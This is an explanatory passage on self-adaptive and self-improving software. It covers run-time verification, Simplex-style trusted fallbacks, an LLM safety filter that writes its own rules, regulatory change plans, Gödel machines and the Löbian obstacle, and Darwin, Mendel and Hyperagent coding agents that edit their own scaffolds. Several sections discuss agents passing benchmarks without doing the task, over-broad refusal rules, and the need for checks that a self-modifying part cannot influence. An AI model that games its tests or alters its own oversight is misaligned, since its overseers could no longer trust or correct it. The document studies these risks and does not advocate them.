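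Assemblies A and B differ only in their market watch. The other services succeed on 99.8 per cent of calls (analysis), 99.5 per cent (order) and 99 per cent (notification). Let *m* be the reliability of the market watch, so that one round of watching and analysis succeeds with probability *p* = *m* × 0.998. Let *q* be the probability that an analysis leads to a trade, and V the probability that the system eventually reaches the order service. After a successful round, it either goes on to the order or starts again, so

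V = *p* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × V)

which gives

V = *pq* / (1 − *p*(1 − *q*))

The probability that the whole run succeeds is V × 0.995 × 0.99. The last column assumes that half of all analyses lead to a trade.

| Assembly | Market watch reliability | Success if every analysis leads to a trade | Success if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at first | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.935 |
| A, after its market watch deteriorates | 0.900 | 0.885 | 0.803 |
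| B | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.971 |

Both assemblies meet the requirement at first. The controller uses A because its market watch costs half as much per call and is just as fast. When that service's reliability falls to 90 per cent, A no longer meets the requirement, and the controller switches to B. Calinescu and colleagues caused the same deterioration in their experiment, and their controller also switched to the more reliable market watch.

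The accuracy of the answer depends on the measurements. If half of all analyses lead to a trade, the market watch has to succeed on about 95.7 per cent of calls. If a service has failed on 3 of its last 100 calls, its estimated success rate of 97 per cent is high enough, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to about 91.5 per cent, which is too low. A controller could require the lower figure to pass, but it would then need data from many more calls before it could approve a good service, and a new component starts with none.

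The calculation also assumes that a component is equally reliable in every assembly. The cache that mishandles ".gz" files would break this assumption, and the measurements might not show it, because a server that returns an old page without an error appears to have succeeded. Calinescu and colleagues write in their 2012 article of "irrefutable proof" that the chosen changes are correct, but the proof applies to the model, which may differ from the running software.

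### A safety argument with gaps to fill

People who approve a system usually want more than a probability. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is suitable for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers write them for medical devices, nuclear power and air traffic control. If the software later changes its own structure, the argument may describe an assembly that is no longer running.

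The 2017 work introduces ENTRUST, a method that leaves gaps in the argument to be filled with evidence available only during operation. Before release, a verification tool checks a model of the controller for nine general properties, such as never getting stuck and carrying out every plan it makes. Each check took at most 12 minutes. The tool also checks that the system will enter a safe state if it cannot find a suitable configuration in time. After each change, the controller adds its latest results to the argument and stores the new version.

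One case study simulated an underwater vehicle that collects data about the ocean with three sensors. For every 10 metres travelled, it had to take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules. If it found no suitable configuration within two seconds, it had to stop. The controller chose from 147 configurations, each pairing one of seven selections of sensors with one of 21 speeds.

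In one test, the vehicle was using sensors 2 and 3 at 2.8 metres per second when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements a second to one. The controller replaced it with sensor 1 and raised the speed to 3.2 metres per second. If it had kept its original settings, the vehicle would have taken only 13 measurements per 10 metres. In 120 further experiments with three to six sensors and varying energy costs, the controller found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

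The trading system, the other case study, had two providers for each of six services, and therefore 64 configurations. In its safe state, it skipped the order service so that it would not trade on old or incorrect data.

Checking every configuration took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system, or under 30 milliseconds per configuration. At that rate, checking all 42 web servers would take just over a second, but checking the 3.5 billion assemblies of the program with twenty interfaces would take over three years. Each configuration also takes longer to check in larger systems, and Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.

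ENTRUST provides evidence only about the controller of a self-adaptive system. It assumes that the software under control, the requirements and the response to each reconfiguration command are correct. For self-assembling software, the last assumption leaves the whole problem of making hot swaps safe unaddressed. The tests used simulated faults, and the researchers acknowledge that they had not yet gathered the industrial evidence they would need before approaching a regulator.

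Operators could read the updated argument and approve major changes before they happen. That could work for an underwater vehicle that can wait for instructions, but it is impractical for a web server that considers a new assembly every ten seconds.

### A simple part in reserve

The Simplex design lets engineers use an unverified component by pairing it with a simpler, trusted one and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally developed it to try out complex new controllers and to update control software safely while it was running.

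Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the underlying idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, bubble sort, is correct but cannot prove the same of a faster one. They can still use the faster program in this way:

1. They run the two programs separately, so that a fault in the fast one cannot damage the slow one.
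2. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a verified component, which prevents it from adding, removing or altering items.
3. They set a time limit based on the speed the fast program is supposed to achieve.
4. If it finishes in time, the verified component goes through the list once to check that it is in order.
5. If the list is out of order or the time runs out, bubble sort does the job.

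The result is always correct, no matter who or what wrote the fast program. This would suit the Lancaster pool because the controller could try a sorting component from a language model or an evolutionary search without first proving it correct. In the worst case, users wait for the time limit and then for bubble sort. If the time limit is 1 second and bubble sort takes 20 seconds, users are guaranteed a result in about 21 seconds.

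Sorting is an unusually good case because checking that a list is sorted is much quicker than sorting it. To find out whether a cache has returned the current version of a page, the server might have to read the file from disk, which is the work the cache is supposed to save. The server could check only a random sample of pages, but users would then receive some outdated ones.

With machines that move, it is often impossible to check whether a single command is correct, so the monitor allows a command if the trusted controller could still recover the machine afterward. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller runs sophisticated software, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which engineers had understood and relied on for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one can handle.

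*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller does not need to do everything the advanced one does. It might only bring a vehicle to a stop. But the monitor has to hand over control early enough. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that a safe switching rule depends on knowing the states from which the trusted controller can recover. If engineers overestimate this set of states, the switch may come too late, and if they underestimate it, the system will rarely use the advanced controller. They also have to design a new rule for each system.

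Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works despite the faults it is meant to cover. A self-assembling system would also have to keep this trusted simple part out of the controller's reach and leave its data in a form the simple part can read. Knight Capital found that old code is not a safe backup just because it is old.

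### Releasing a new assembly gradually

Engineers often give a new version to a small share of users first and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. If problems appear, they return everyone to the old version (a rollback). Releasing gradually tests the real program under real conditions and can reveal faults that no rule or model covered, but the first users bear the risk.

Suppose a website receives a million requests a day, and a new assembly gives a wrong answer to one request in 10,000. If the assembly handles 1 per cent of the traffic for a day, the probability that the fault occurs at least once is

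1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

After three days the probability is about 95 per cent. Someone still has to notice the wrong answers, and one or two among thousands of requests may look like ordinary errors.

REX sends all the traffic to each new assembly for ten seconds. On this website that would be about 116 requests, with only about a 1 per cent chance that the fault would occur. Testing more carefully would slow adaptation, because giving each of the 42 assemblies a full day with 1 per cent of the traffic would take six weeks. Testing them all on the same day would be faster, but 42 per cent of the traffic would then go through assemblies on trial.

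A rollback restores the earlier code but may not undo what the new version did while it was running. It cannot recall an e-mail or cancel a trade on an exchange, and it does not repair records the new version damaged. Before releasing a component, engineers therefore need a separate plan for reversing or correcting its effects.

### A safeguard that writes its own rules

Run-time verification updates its estimates, but people set the requirements. Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, goes further with the Self-Improving Safety Framework, in which the safety rules themselves change. It protects a language model from requests for harmful material and handles each request as follows:

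1. A filter compares the request with its current rules and can block it at once. It has no rules at the start.
2. If the request passes, the protected model writes an answer.
3. A second model, GPT-4o, judges the request and the answer together. If it considers the answer harmful, the system withholds it.
4. A third model, GPT-4 Turbo, then writes a new rule to stop similar requests. The rule takes effect immediately, although a person can later switch it off.

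Some rules match patterns of words, and others compare the meaning of a request with that of an earlier harmful one. For example, after the request "How to pick a lock", the system wrote a rule that blocks "how to", "instructions" or "guide" when "pick a lock" follows closely. This rule could also block someone who asks how to pick a lock for a bicycle, meaning how to choose one.

Slater ran five trials with 520 harmful requests each, using a model without safety training. On average, the system wrote 240 rules per trial, and harmful answers got through for 0.27 per cent of requests. The filter blocked 278 of the 520 requests before they reached the model. In a separate test, rules learned from 260 requests blocked 178 of another 260 that the system had not seen.

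Slater acknowledges that the judge provides most of the protection and would keep the attack success rate low even without the filter, so these results do not show that changing the rules made the system much safer. The new rules mainly save time and money, since the filter takes 11 to 15 milliseconds and the judge about a second. The experiments also relied on the judge for measurement, so harmful answers it missed could make the results look better than they were.

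The rules also blocked an average of 4.4 per cent of harmless requests across the five trials. In another test, the judge wrongly flagged 8 of 200 harmless exchanges. A harmless request has to pass both the filter and the judge, so the total error rate may be higher than either figure. Llama Guard 4, a fixed safety filter from Meta, flagged far more harmless requests, 43 per cent, and missed 7.9 per cent of the harmful ones.

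An attacker could try to exploit the learning by sending requests designed to make the system learn very broad rules, so that it refuses much of its ordinary work. Slater did not test this, attacks spread over several messages, or attacks hidden in encoded text.

Attackers find new methods faster than people can write and release new rules, which is a good reason to let a safeguard add narrow restrictions quickly. It is a much weaker reason to let the safeguard alter the standard of harm or remove old restrictions, because a mistake could then also affect the checks that should detect it. In this framework, the rule-writer does not edit the judge, but the judge is a commercial service that its provider may change without notice, so it still needs regular testing.

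Adding restrictions can also be dangerous. During Amazon's outage, automatic health checks removed working machines from service, and a safeguard that became stricter could have removed even more. A safer version of Slater's design would test every new rule on a fixed collection of harmless requests before activating it, and reject any rule that blocks too many of them. People would choose the collection and the limit, and the learning program would have no access to either.

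### Approving changes before they happen

Regulators usually approve a particular version of a product. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under this rule, frequent improvements to AI software would require many applications. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without applying again.

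The FDA's guidance for AI software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, appeared in final form in December 2024, and the agency reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the intended changes;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing the result and releasing it;
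- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how one change affects another.

The guidance is not binding, but it indicates what the FDA expects. It recommends that the maker keep to a limited number of specific changes that it can verify, and it covers both automatic changes and those made by people.

For example, a program might look for broken bones in X-rays. Its plan could allow retraining on images from two new types of scanner, provided the retrained version finds at least as many broken bones as before in a separate set of test images and raises no more false alarms. If a retrained version failed this test, the maker could not release it under the plan. A version that also looked for tumours would have a new purpose and need a new application.

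The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

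When a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial under the Act if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs and reinforce the bias.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a law postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for specified uses, such as recruitment, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts, begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

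From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will require a maker's risk assessment to include dangers that could foreseeably arise as a machine's "self-evolving behaviour" develops. An independent body will have to assess software with such behaviour if it uses machine learning to perform a safety function.

The regulation also limits what the machine may learn. The machine must not go beyond its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a dangerous situation, even while the machine is learning. A safeguard could still adapt, but only within those limits.

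### Could an open pool fit such a plan?

If engineers approve only a closed pool of a few assemblies and test every switch between them, they could list every assembly and switch in a plan for the regulator. The controller could then choose a different assembly every ten seconds without doing anything the regulator has not considered.

A pool that accepts new components is harder to fit into such a plan. One argument for allowing it is that regulators already approve some changes without knowing the exact result. When a maker retrains the X-ray program, nobody can list its new internal values beforehand, so the plan specifies the data, the procedure and the test. A plan for a web server could likewise require a new cache to use the existing interface, satisfy a contract, have no network access and pass specified tests with the other components.

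The comparison is weakest in testing. The X-ray program does the same task before and after retraining, so the maker can compare both versions on the same images. For a new component, the plan would also need tests of combinations and switches, and the number of these grows with each addition to the pool. Such a plan might work for a small pool whose components all come from the maker's own programmers. A plan that allowed "any component that improves performance" would be too vague, because the maker could not assess the risks in advance.

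A system that writes new functions, as SelfEvolve does, fits even less well. If someone asks a medical program for a new function, that function may change the purpose for which the regulator approved the program. When a program uses tools from public marketplaces, its maker does not know who will write the next tool or what it will do.

The plan does not have to include every change. Under the AI Act, an unplanned change is substantial only if it affects compliance or the intended purpose, and US rules do not require a new application for every minor change to a device. Switching to a faster hash table might therefore not need new approval. But someone has to decide whether a change is minor, and if the controller did this automatically, its method for deciding would also need approval.

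Rushby, whose work Calinescu and colleagues cite, argued that each new configuration should be certified at run time. ENTRUST shows how a controller could produce some of the evidence, but a regulator would have to trust the program that evaluates it. A more cautious arrangement would let the system search for new components at any time but keep them out of the live pool. Engineers could then test the promising ones and include them in the next version they submit for approval.

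## AI agents that rewrite their own code

Testing a new component before adding it to the pool checks only a sample of its behaviour. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) set a much stricter rule, under which a program may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Such proofs are hard to obtain, and nobody has made this approach practical. The AI agents that now edit their own code use tests instead, so they lack the guarantee that a proof would provide.

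### A program that waits for a proof

A Gödel machine starts with two programs, which Schmidhuber together calls *p*. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. The machine also stores axioms, which are statements assumed without proof, describing its hardware, surroundings, starting code and goal. The goal is a utility function *u*, typically the total reward expected from now until the end of the machine's life.

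The proof searcher works in a loop:

1. It writes a candidate program, called *switchprog*, that would change *p*.
2. It tries to prove the statement *u*(run *switchprog* now) > *u*(keep *p*).
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may rewrite any part of *p*, including the proof searcher.
4. If it does not, it tries another candidate or another proof.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of keeping *p* and continuing the search, so it includes the reward from any better rewrite the search would find later. Suppose a rewrite available today would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but a little more searching would lead to one worth 150. Keeping *p* is then worth about 150, and the machine cannot prove that 110 is more. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine makes globally optimal.

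This result assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it applies only to the world they describe. If an axiom about the hardware is wrong, a valid proof can still lead to a harmful rewrite.

Some proofs would be easy. Schmidhuber gives the example of a change that doubles the speed of one subroutine in the proof searcher. The time saved over the machine's long running time would clearly outweigh the moment it takes to make the change, so the machine would not need to calculate its exact future reward.

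### Why such proofs are rarely available

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. If the claim that an improvement is useful is one of those statements, a Gödel machine cannot make the improvement, even with unlimited time. With limited time and memory, it also cannot make improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

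Finding a proof can take an extremely long time. The searcher tests small programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs less time because there are so many of them. Schmidhuber shows that this search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-writing program would take by itself. But if these programs use ten possible instructions and the best one is 50 instructions long, the constant is about 10⁵⁰. The machine could replace its search with a faster one, but only after proving that the replacement was worthwhile.

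Language models add a more practical problem, because nobody can write the axioms a proof would need. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider a programming agent that gains a tool for running tests. Even a tool that seems so useful may suit one setup but confuse an agent in another, depending on how its model was trained. The axioms would have to predict how a particular model responds to the tool, and at present the only way to find out is to try it.

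### The Löbian obstacle

A further difficulty arises when a program's successor will keep acting, or rewriting itself, based on its own proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a pattern of tiles. They refined the work at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents a self-improving AI's ability to reason reliably about its future versions as part of keeping it aligned with human interests.

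The first agent, the parent, must decide whether to build its successor, the child. The child takes an action only after proving that the action is safe.

If the parent could predict all the child's actions, it could check them one by one. But a child worth building may find actions that never occurred to the parent. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use the name Vingean principle for the requirement that a parent be able to trust a child without predicting what it will do. The parent therefore needs a general argument:

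1. Whatever the child does, it will have proved safe.
2. Whatever it has proved safe is safe.
3. So whatever the child does is safe.

The parent can establish the first line by reading the child's code. The second line causes the trouble. Let T be the formal system in which both agents write their proofs, and let □φ stand for "T contains a proof of φ". The second line then becomes □φ → φ for every statement φ of the form "this action is safe". Löb's theorem restricts when T can prove such a line:

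If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can therefore prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. If T proved this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 1 = 2 and the claim that every action is safe, and the child's safety check would no longer exclude anything.

The proof of the theorem is short. We can use Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves L, then φ".

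1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → φ, because that is what L means. T can also check its own proofs, so it proves □L. These two results give φ. All of this reasoning is possible inside T, so T proves □L → □φ.
2. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 1, this gives □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
4. T can check that proof, so it also proves □L.
5. Steps 2 and 4 together give φ.

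Nothing in these steps depends on whether φ is true.

The parent can accept any proof it can check line by line, but it cannot accept in advance, by this direct route, all the proofs that an equally strong child may find. A mathematician who believes that T is reliable will conclude that the child is safe, but the parent cannot prove this inside T. A Gödel machine can meet the same obstacle, because the value of a rewrite depends partly on later rewrites, which will rest on proofs that do not exist yet.

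### Ways round the obstacle

A parent agent can trust a child agent that uses a weaker formal system. If the parent's system consists of T and the extra axiom that T is reliable, the parent can accept the proofs of a child that uses T alone. The child then needs a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the last, until eventually an agent can't trust any successor.

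Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to stop this decline. One uses an endless series of systems in which system *n* trusts the next if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some much stronger theory, such as standard set theory. The first system can verify this condition for any particular number but cannot prove it for all numbers at once, which keeps Löb's theorem from making the systems inconsistent. But the first system also proves that the condition fails for some number, so an agent that reasoned this way would believe that set theory contradicts itself, which almost no mathematician believes.

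Another method adds an unspecified number *k* to the system. When *k* is greater than zero, the parent may conclude that an action is safe for *k* − 1 steps if the child proves that it is safe for *k* steps. From outside the system, we can make *k* as large as we like, so the chain of agents can be arbitrarily long. But it is unclear how the agent itself should interpret *k*.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem that applies to reasoners with limited memory and speed, so the problem may remain even for real computers, which have these limits.

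Probability offers a more natural solution. Demski and colleagues build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They consider an agent that chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy specifies an action for every situation. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that policies with the same outward behaviour yield the same utility. For every policy that includes self-modification, another acts identically without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent.

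Demski and colleagues call this theorem unsatisfying because an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation has no later decisions to trust. For an agent that decides one action at a time, their first proof needs the extra assumption that its separate decisions fit together well. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then try weaker ones. They present all the results as mathematical sketches, still far from practical advice for people who build AI systems.

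### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but drops the requirement for proof. It consists of programming agents, each built from a language model and a scaffold, which is the ordinary code, prompts and tools that turn the model into an agent. The agents can edit only the scaffold, so the model stays the same.

The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands and could view or replace whole files. From there, the system repeated these steps:

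1. It selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores have a better chance, and so do agents with few working children. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test runs, diagnoses what went wrong and proposes one new feature.
3. It receives this proposal as a programming task and edits a copy of its own scaffold. The edited copy is the child.
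4. The system runs the child on benchmark tasks. It begins with ten, to find out whether the child can still edit code, and gives promising agents more.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it goes into the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them and never reached their descendants.

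Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent often has to edit several files to solve one. Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0 per cent of the tasks and the best agent solved 50.0 per cent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

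The search had used only 50 Polyglot tasks, on which the best agent scored 38.0 per cent. Some drop on the full benchmark was likely, because the top score among many agents on a small sample is usually partly due to luck. A score of 38 per cent on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

A human programmer might have made the same changes. The agents learned to view part of a file and to replace a single passage instead of the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one.

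Two control experiments tested which parts of the method mattered. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so improvements in the agents' programming did not improve the modifications. Its scores rose early and then levelled off. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working version, so one bad edit made later progress harder. The full system outscored both controls on both benchmarks.

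The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the first scaffold solved 19.0 per cent of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weak, with the best Polyglot agent scoring 24.5 per cent against 20.0 per cent for the first agent.

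### What the SWE-bench score is worth

Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that people had checked to make sure each could be solved. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that found serious faults in this benchmark, as the news site The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems that OpenAI examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so this share does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the problems with faulty tests still make up about a sixth of it.

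These faults affect the 50 per cent score as a measure of programming ability more than the comparison with 20 per cent. Both agents used the same model, so both had access to any solutions it had memorised. But a better scaffold might help a model use those solutions, which could account for some of the rise. Because of the faulty tests, the search also sometimes rewarded agents for guessing what a test expected. The Polyglot results are therefore useful support for the comparison. Zhang and colleagues consider that benchmark less likely to be in the training data, and the agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the first agent's score on it.

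### Changing the procedure that makes the changes

Robeyns and colleagues published the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a single agent that solves programming problems and edits its own code, in 2025, at about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, credit it with showing that an agent with basic file-editing tools can improve its own performance. The agent may change its code as freely as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but its search is narrower. The system keeps an archive of earlier agents and their results and always picks the best performer to make the next edit. It can get stuck because it does not branch from weaker agents.

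In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's test records into a proposal for the next change, and the agents cannot alter it. The system also relies on self-editing being a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at rewriting its own code. Improvement at another kind of task, such as writing poetry, would not necessarily have this effect.

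*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent can modify any part of the program, including itself. The meta agent is given the location of the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left, and is instructed to change any part of the code.

Researchers tested hyperagents on programming, reviewing research papers, designing rewards for robot training, and grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. On Polyglot, a programming benchmark, the gains were comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In paper review and robotics, hyperagents did significantly better than earlier self-improving systems that had not been adapted to those tasks. The meta agents also added features without being asked, such as a lasting memory and a record of how performance had changed.

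The most informative experiment moved hyperagents from paper review and robotics to grading mathematics. They still produced good task agents for the new subject, and nearly all the benefit came from the transferred meta agent. This suggests that they had learned something general about how to improve a program.

Zhang and colleagues are cautious about how far the self-improvement extends. Their experiments used fixed sets of tasks and a fixed language model, and in the main experiments the rule for selecting parents was fixed too. The results do not establish that improvement speeds up over time or continues without limit.

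### The Mendel Gödel Machine

The systems above often base an edit on little evidence. HGM, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, bases each edit on one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine builds on HGM. Liu and colleagues keep that kind of edit and add two others. An agent may compare its own attempts at two different tasks and look for a weakness behind both. It may also compare its attempt at a task with another agent's, work out what the other agent did better, and write its own version without copying the code.

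A simplified model shows why comparing failures should help an agent find its own faults. Suppose a task requires five abilities, such as finding the right file and running the tests, and the agent lacks one of them. After a single failure, the agent has a one in five chance of guessing which ability is missing. If it then fails a second task for the same reason, and the two tasks share only two abilities, the chance rises to one in two. If the failures had different causes, however, the comparison could lead the agent to change something that worked.

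The machine chooses which agents to test and which to edit using Thompson sampling, the method REX uses to choose web servers. Its estimate for each agent depends on how many tasks the agent has solved and how many it has failed. When choosing an agent to edit, the machine also counts the results of all that agent's descendants.

Liu and colleagues gave both systems the same starting agent, language model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and number of tests and edits. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

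| Test | First agent | HGM | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, with agents evolved on Polyglot | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, with agents evolved on Polyglot | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, with the model replaced by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 |

The gain on Polyglot is large, but the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. In that row, HGM and the Mendel Gödel Machine differ by three tasks out of 60, on a benchmark that OpenAI had discredited six months earlier. Liu and colleagues could run few independent repetitions because one search took 40 to 96 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

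Chance may explain some of the small differences in this table. Without edits based on other agents, the Mendel Gödel Machine scored 74.6 per cent on Polyglot, while HGM, which uses neither of the new kinds of edit, scored 77.9 per cent. Comparing its own attempts probably does not make an agent worse, so differences of a few points deserve little weight. The tests on unfamiliar benchmarks are more persuasive because the same system did better on all of them, and by larger margins.

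### What the sandboxes do

All the experiments with these three systems ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues imposed time limits, restricted network access and prevented agents from changing the host computer. They monitored the changes, used the archive to trace each agent's ancestry, and did not use the evolved agents for real software development. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour. In the Mendel experiments, agents had no network access and could read the host's files but not alter them.

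A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do during the search, but not after someone gives the finished agent access to real systems. Liu and colleagues warn that a bad edit can persist in an agent's descendants, and they want a fresh safety review before anyone runs such an agent outside a sandbox. The search can also favour agents that pass the test without doing the task, and a sandbox doesn't prevent this.

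Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same method could improve safety if the score included safety. They also suggest that an unmodifiable part could evaluate the rest of the system and stop it. Like the Simplex design, this would need a check that the changing part cannot influence.

### How these agents compare with emergent software

| System | What can change | Who writes the parts | What test decides | What stays fixed |
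|---|---|---|---|---|
| REX web server | The choice of components | Programmers | Response time on incoming requests | The components' code, the objective function and the controller |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and working methods | A language model, starting from an agent people wrote | Share of benchmark tasks solved | The language model, the benchmark, the archive rules and the procedure for proposing changes |
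| Hyperagents | The same, and the procedure for proposing changes | A language model, starting from an agent people wrote | Score on the chosen kind of task | The language model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the selection of parents |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | A language model, starting from an agent people wrote | Share of benchmark tasks solved | The language model, the benchmark, the search rules and the three kinds of edit |

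The systems all search by trying a program, measuring the result and using the measurement to decide what to try next, without a theory of which program is best. All of them must try some options that look poor, and the archive gives those options a second chance, much as Thompson sampling does. As with the web server, anything the score leaves out can get worse unnoticed, so a programming agent that writes insecure code quickly could score highest.

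Self-editing agents differ from REX in the size of the search. REX can list all 42 web servers before it starts, and an engineer could remove some of them. An agent that edits Python code can in principle write any program, so no such list exists. Declared interfaces also do not limit where new code may go. Almost the only structural requirement for a child of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that it still runs and can still edit code.

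REX and the agent systems also differ in when the change happens. REX swaps components while the server is answering requests, which is why hot swaps and hybrid states matter so much. The agent systems edit a copy and start that copy fresh for testing, while the parent stays unchanged in the archive. This avoids the problem of half-finished tasks but makes the process far too slow to follow changing conditions. The controller in REX chooses an assembly every ten seconds, while one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced agents for a benchmark that did not change. SelfEvolve is closer to REX because it adds new functions to a program already in use.

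The most important difference for safety is whether the part that makes the changes can itself change. After a thousand trials, REX has more data on its components, but it still chooses among them by the same method. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each new agent can become the editor of the next, so an improvement can make later improvements easier, and a fault in an editor can affect everything it edits. Hyperagents can also change the procedure for proposing changes, which brings them closer to the fourth degree of structural change. The program that runs the tests and maintains the archive still stayed outside the agents' control. Zhang and colleagues report only preliminary experiments in which hyperagents improved the rule for selecting parents.

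### AI that helps to build its successors

AI companies also use AI to build AI, on a much larger scale. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared code base in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

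OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), from the news site Help Net Security, reports that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

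These figures come from the companies themselves, and a share of merged code measures volume rather than importance. A person who writes one line that sets a project's direction may contribute more than a model that writes the next thousand. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a less favorable independent check, in which agents were given questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

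The companies' work extends to the language model, which the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors do not modify. Zhang and colleagues left training new models to future work because it takes so much computing power. When Claude writes code for Anthropic, that code does not change the Claude that wrote it. The code may contribute to a later model, which comes from a separate training run and which people can test before they release it. The web server in REX, by contrast, may be running with a different cache ten seconds from now, while it is still serving users.

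## Faults that survive self-modification

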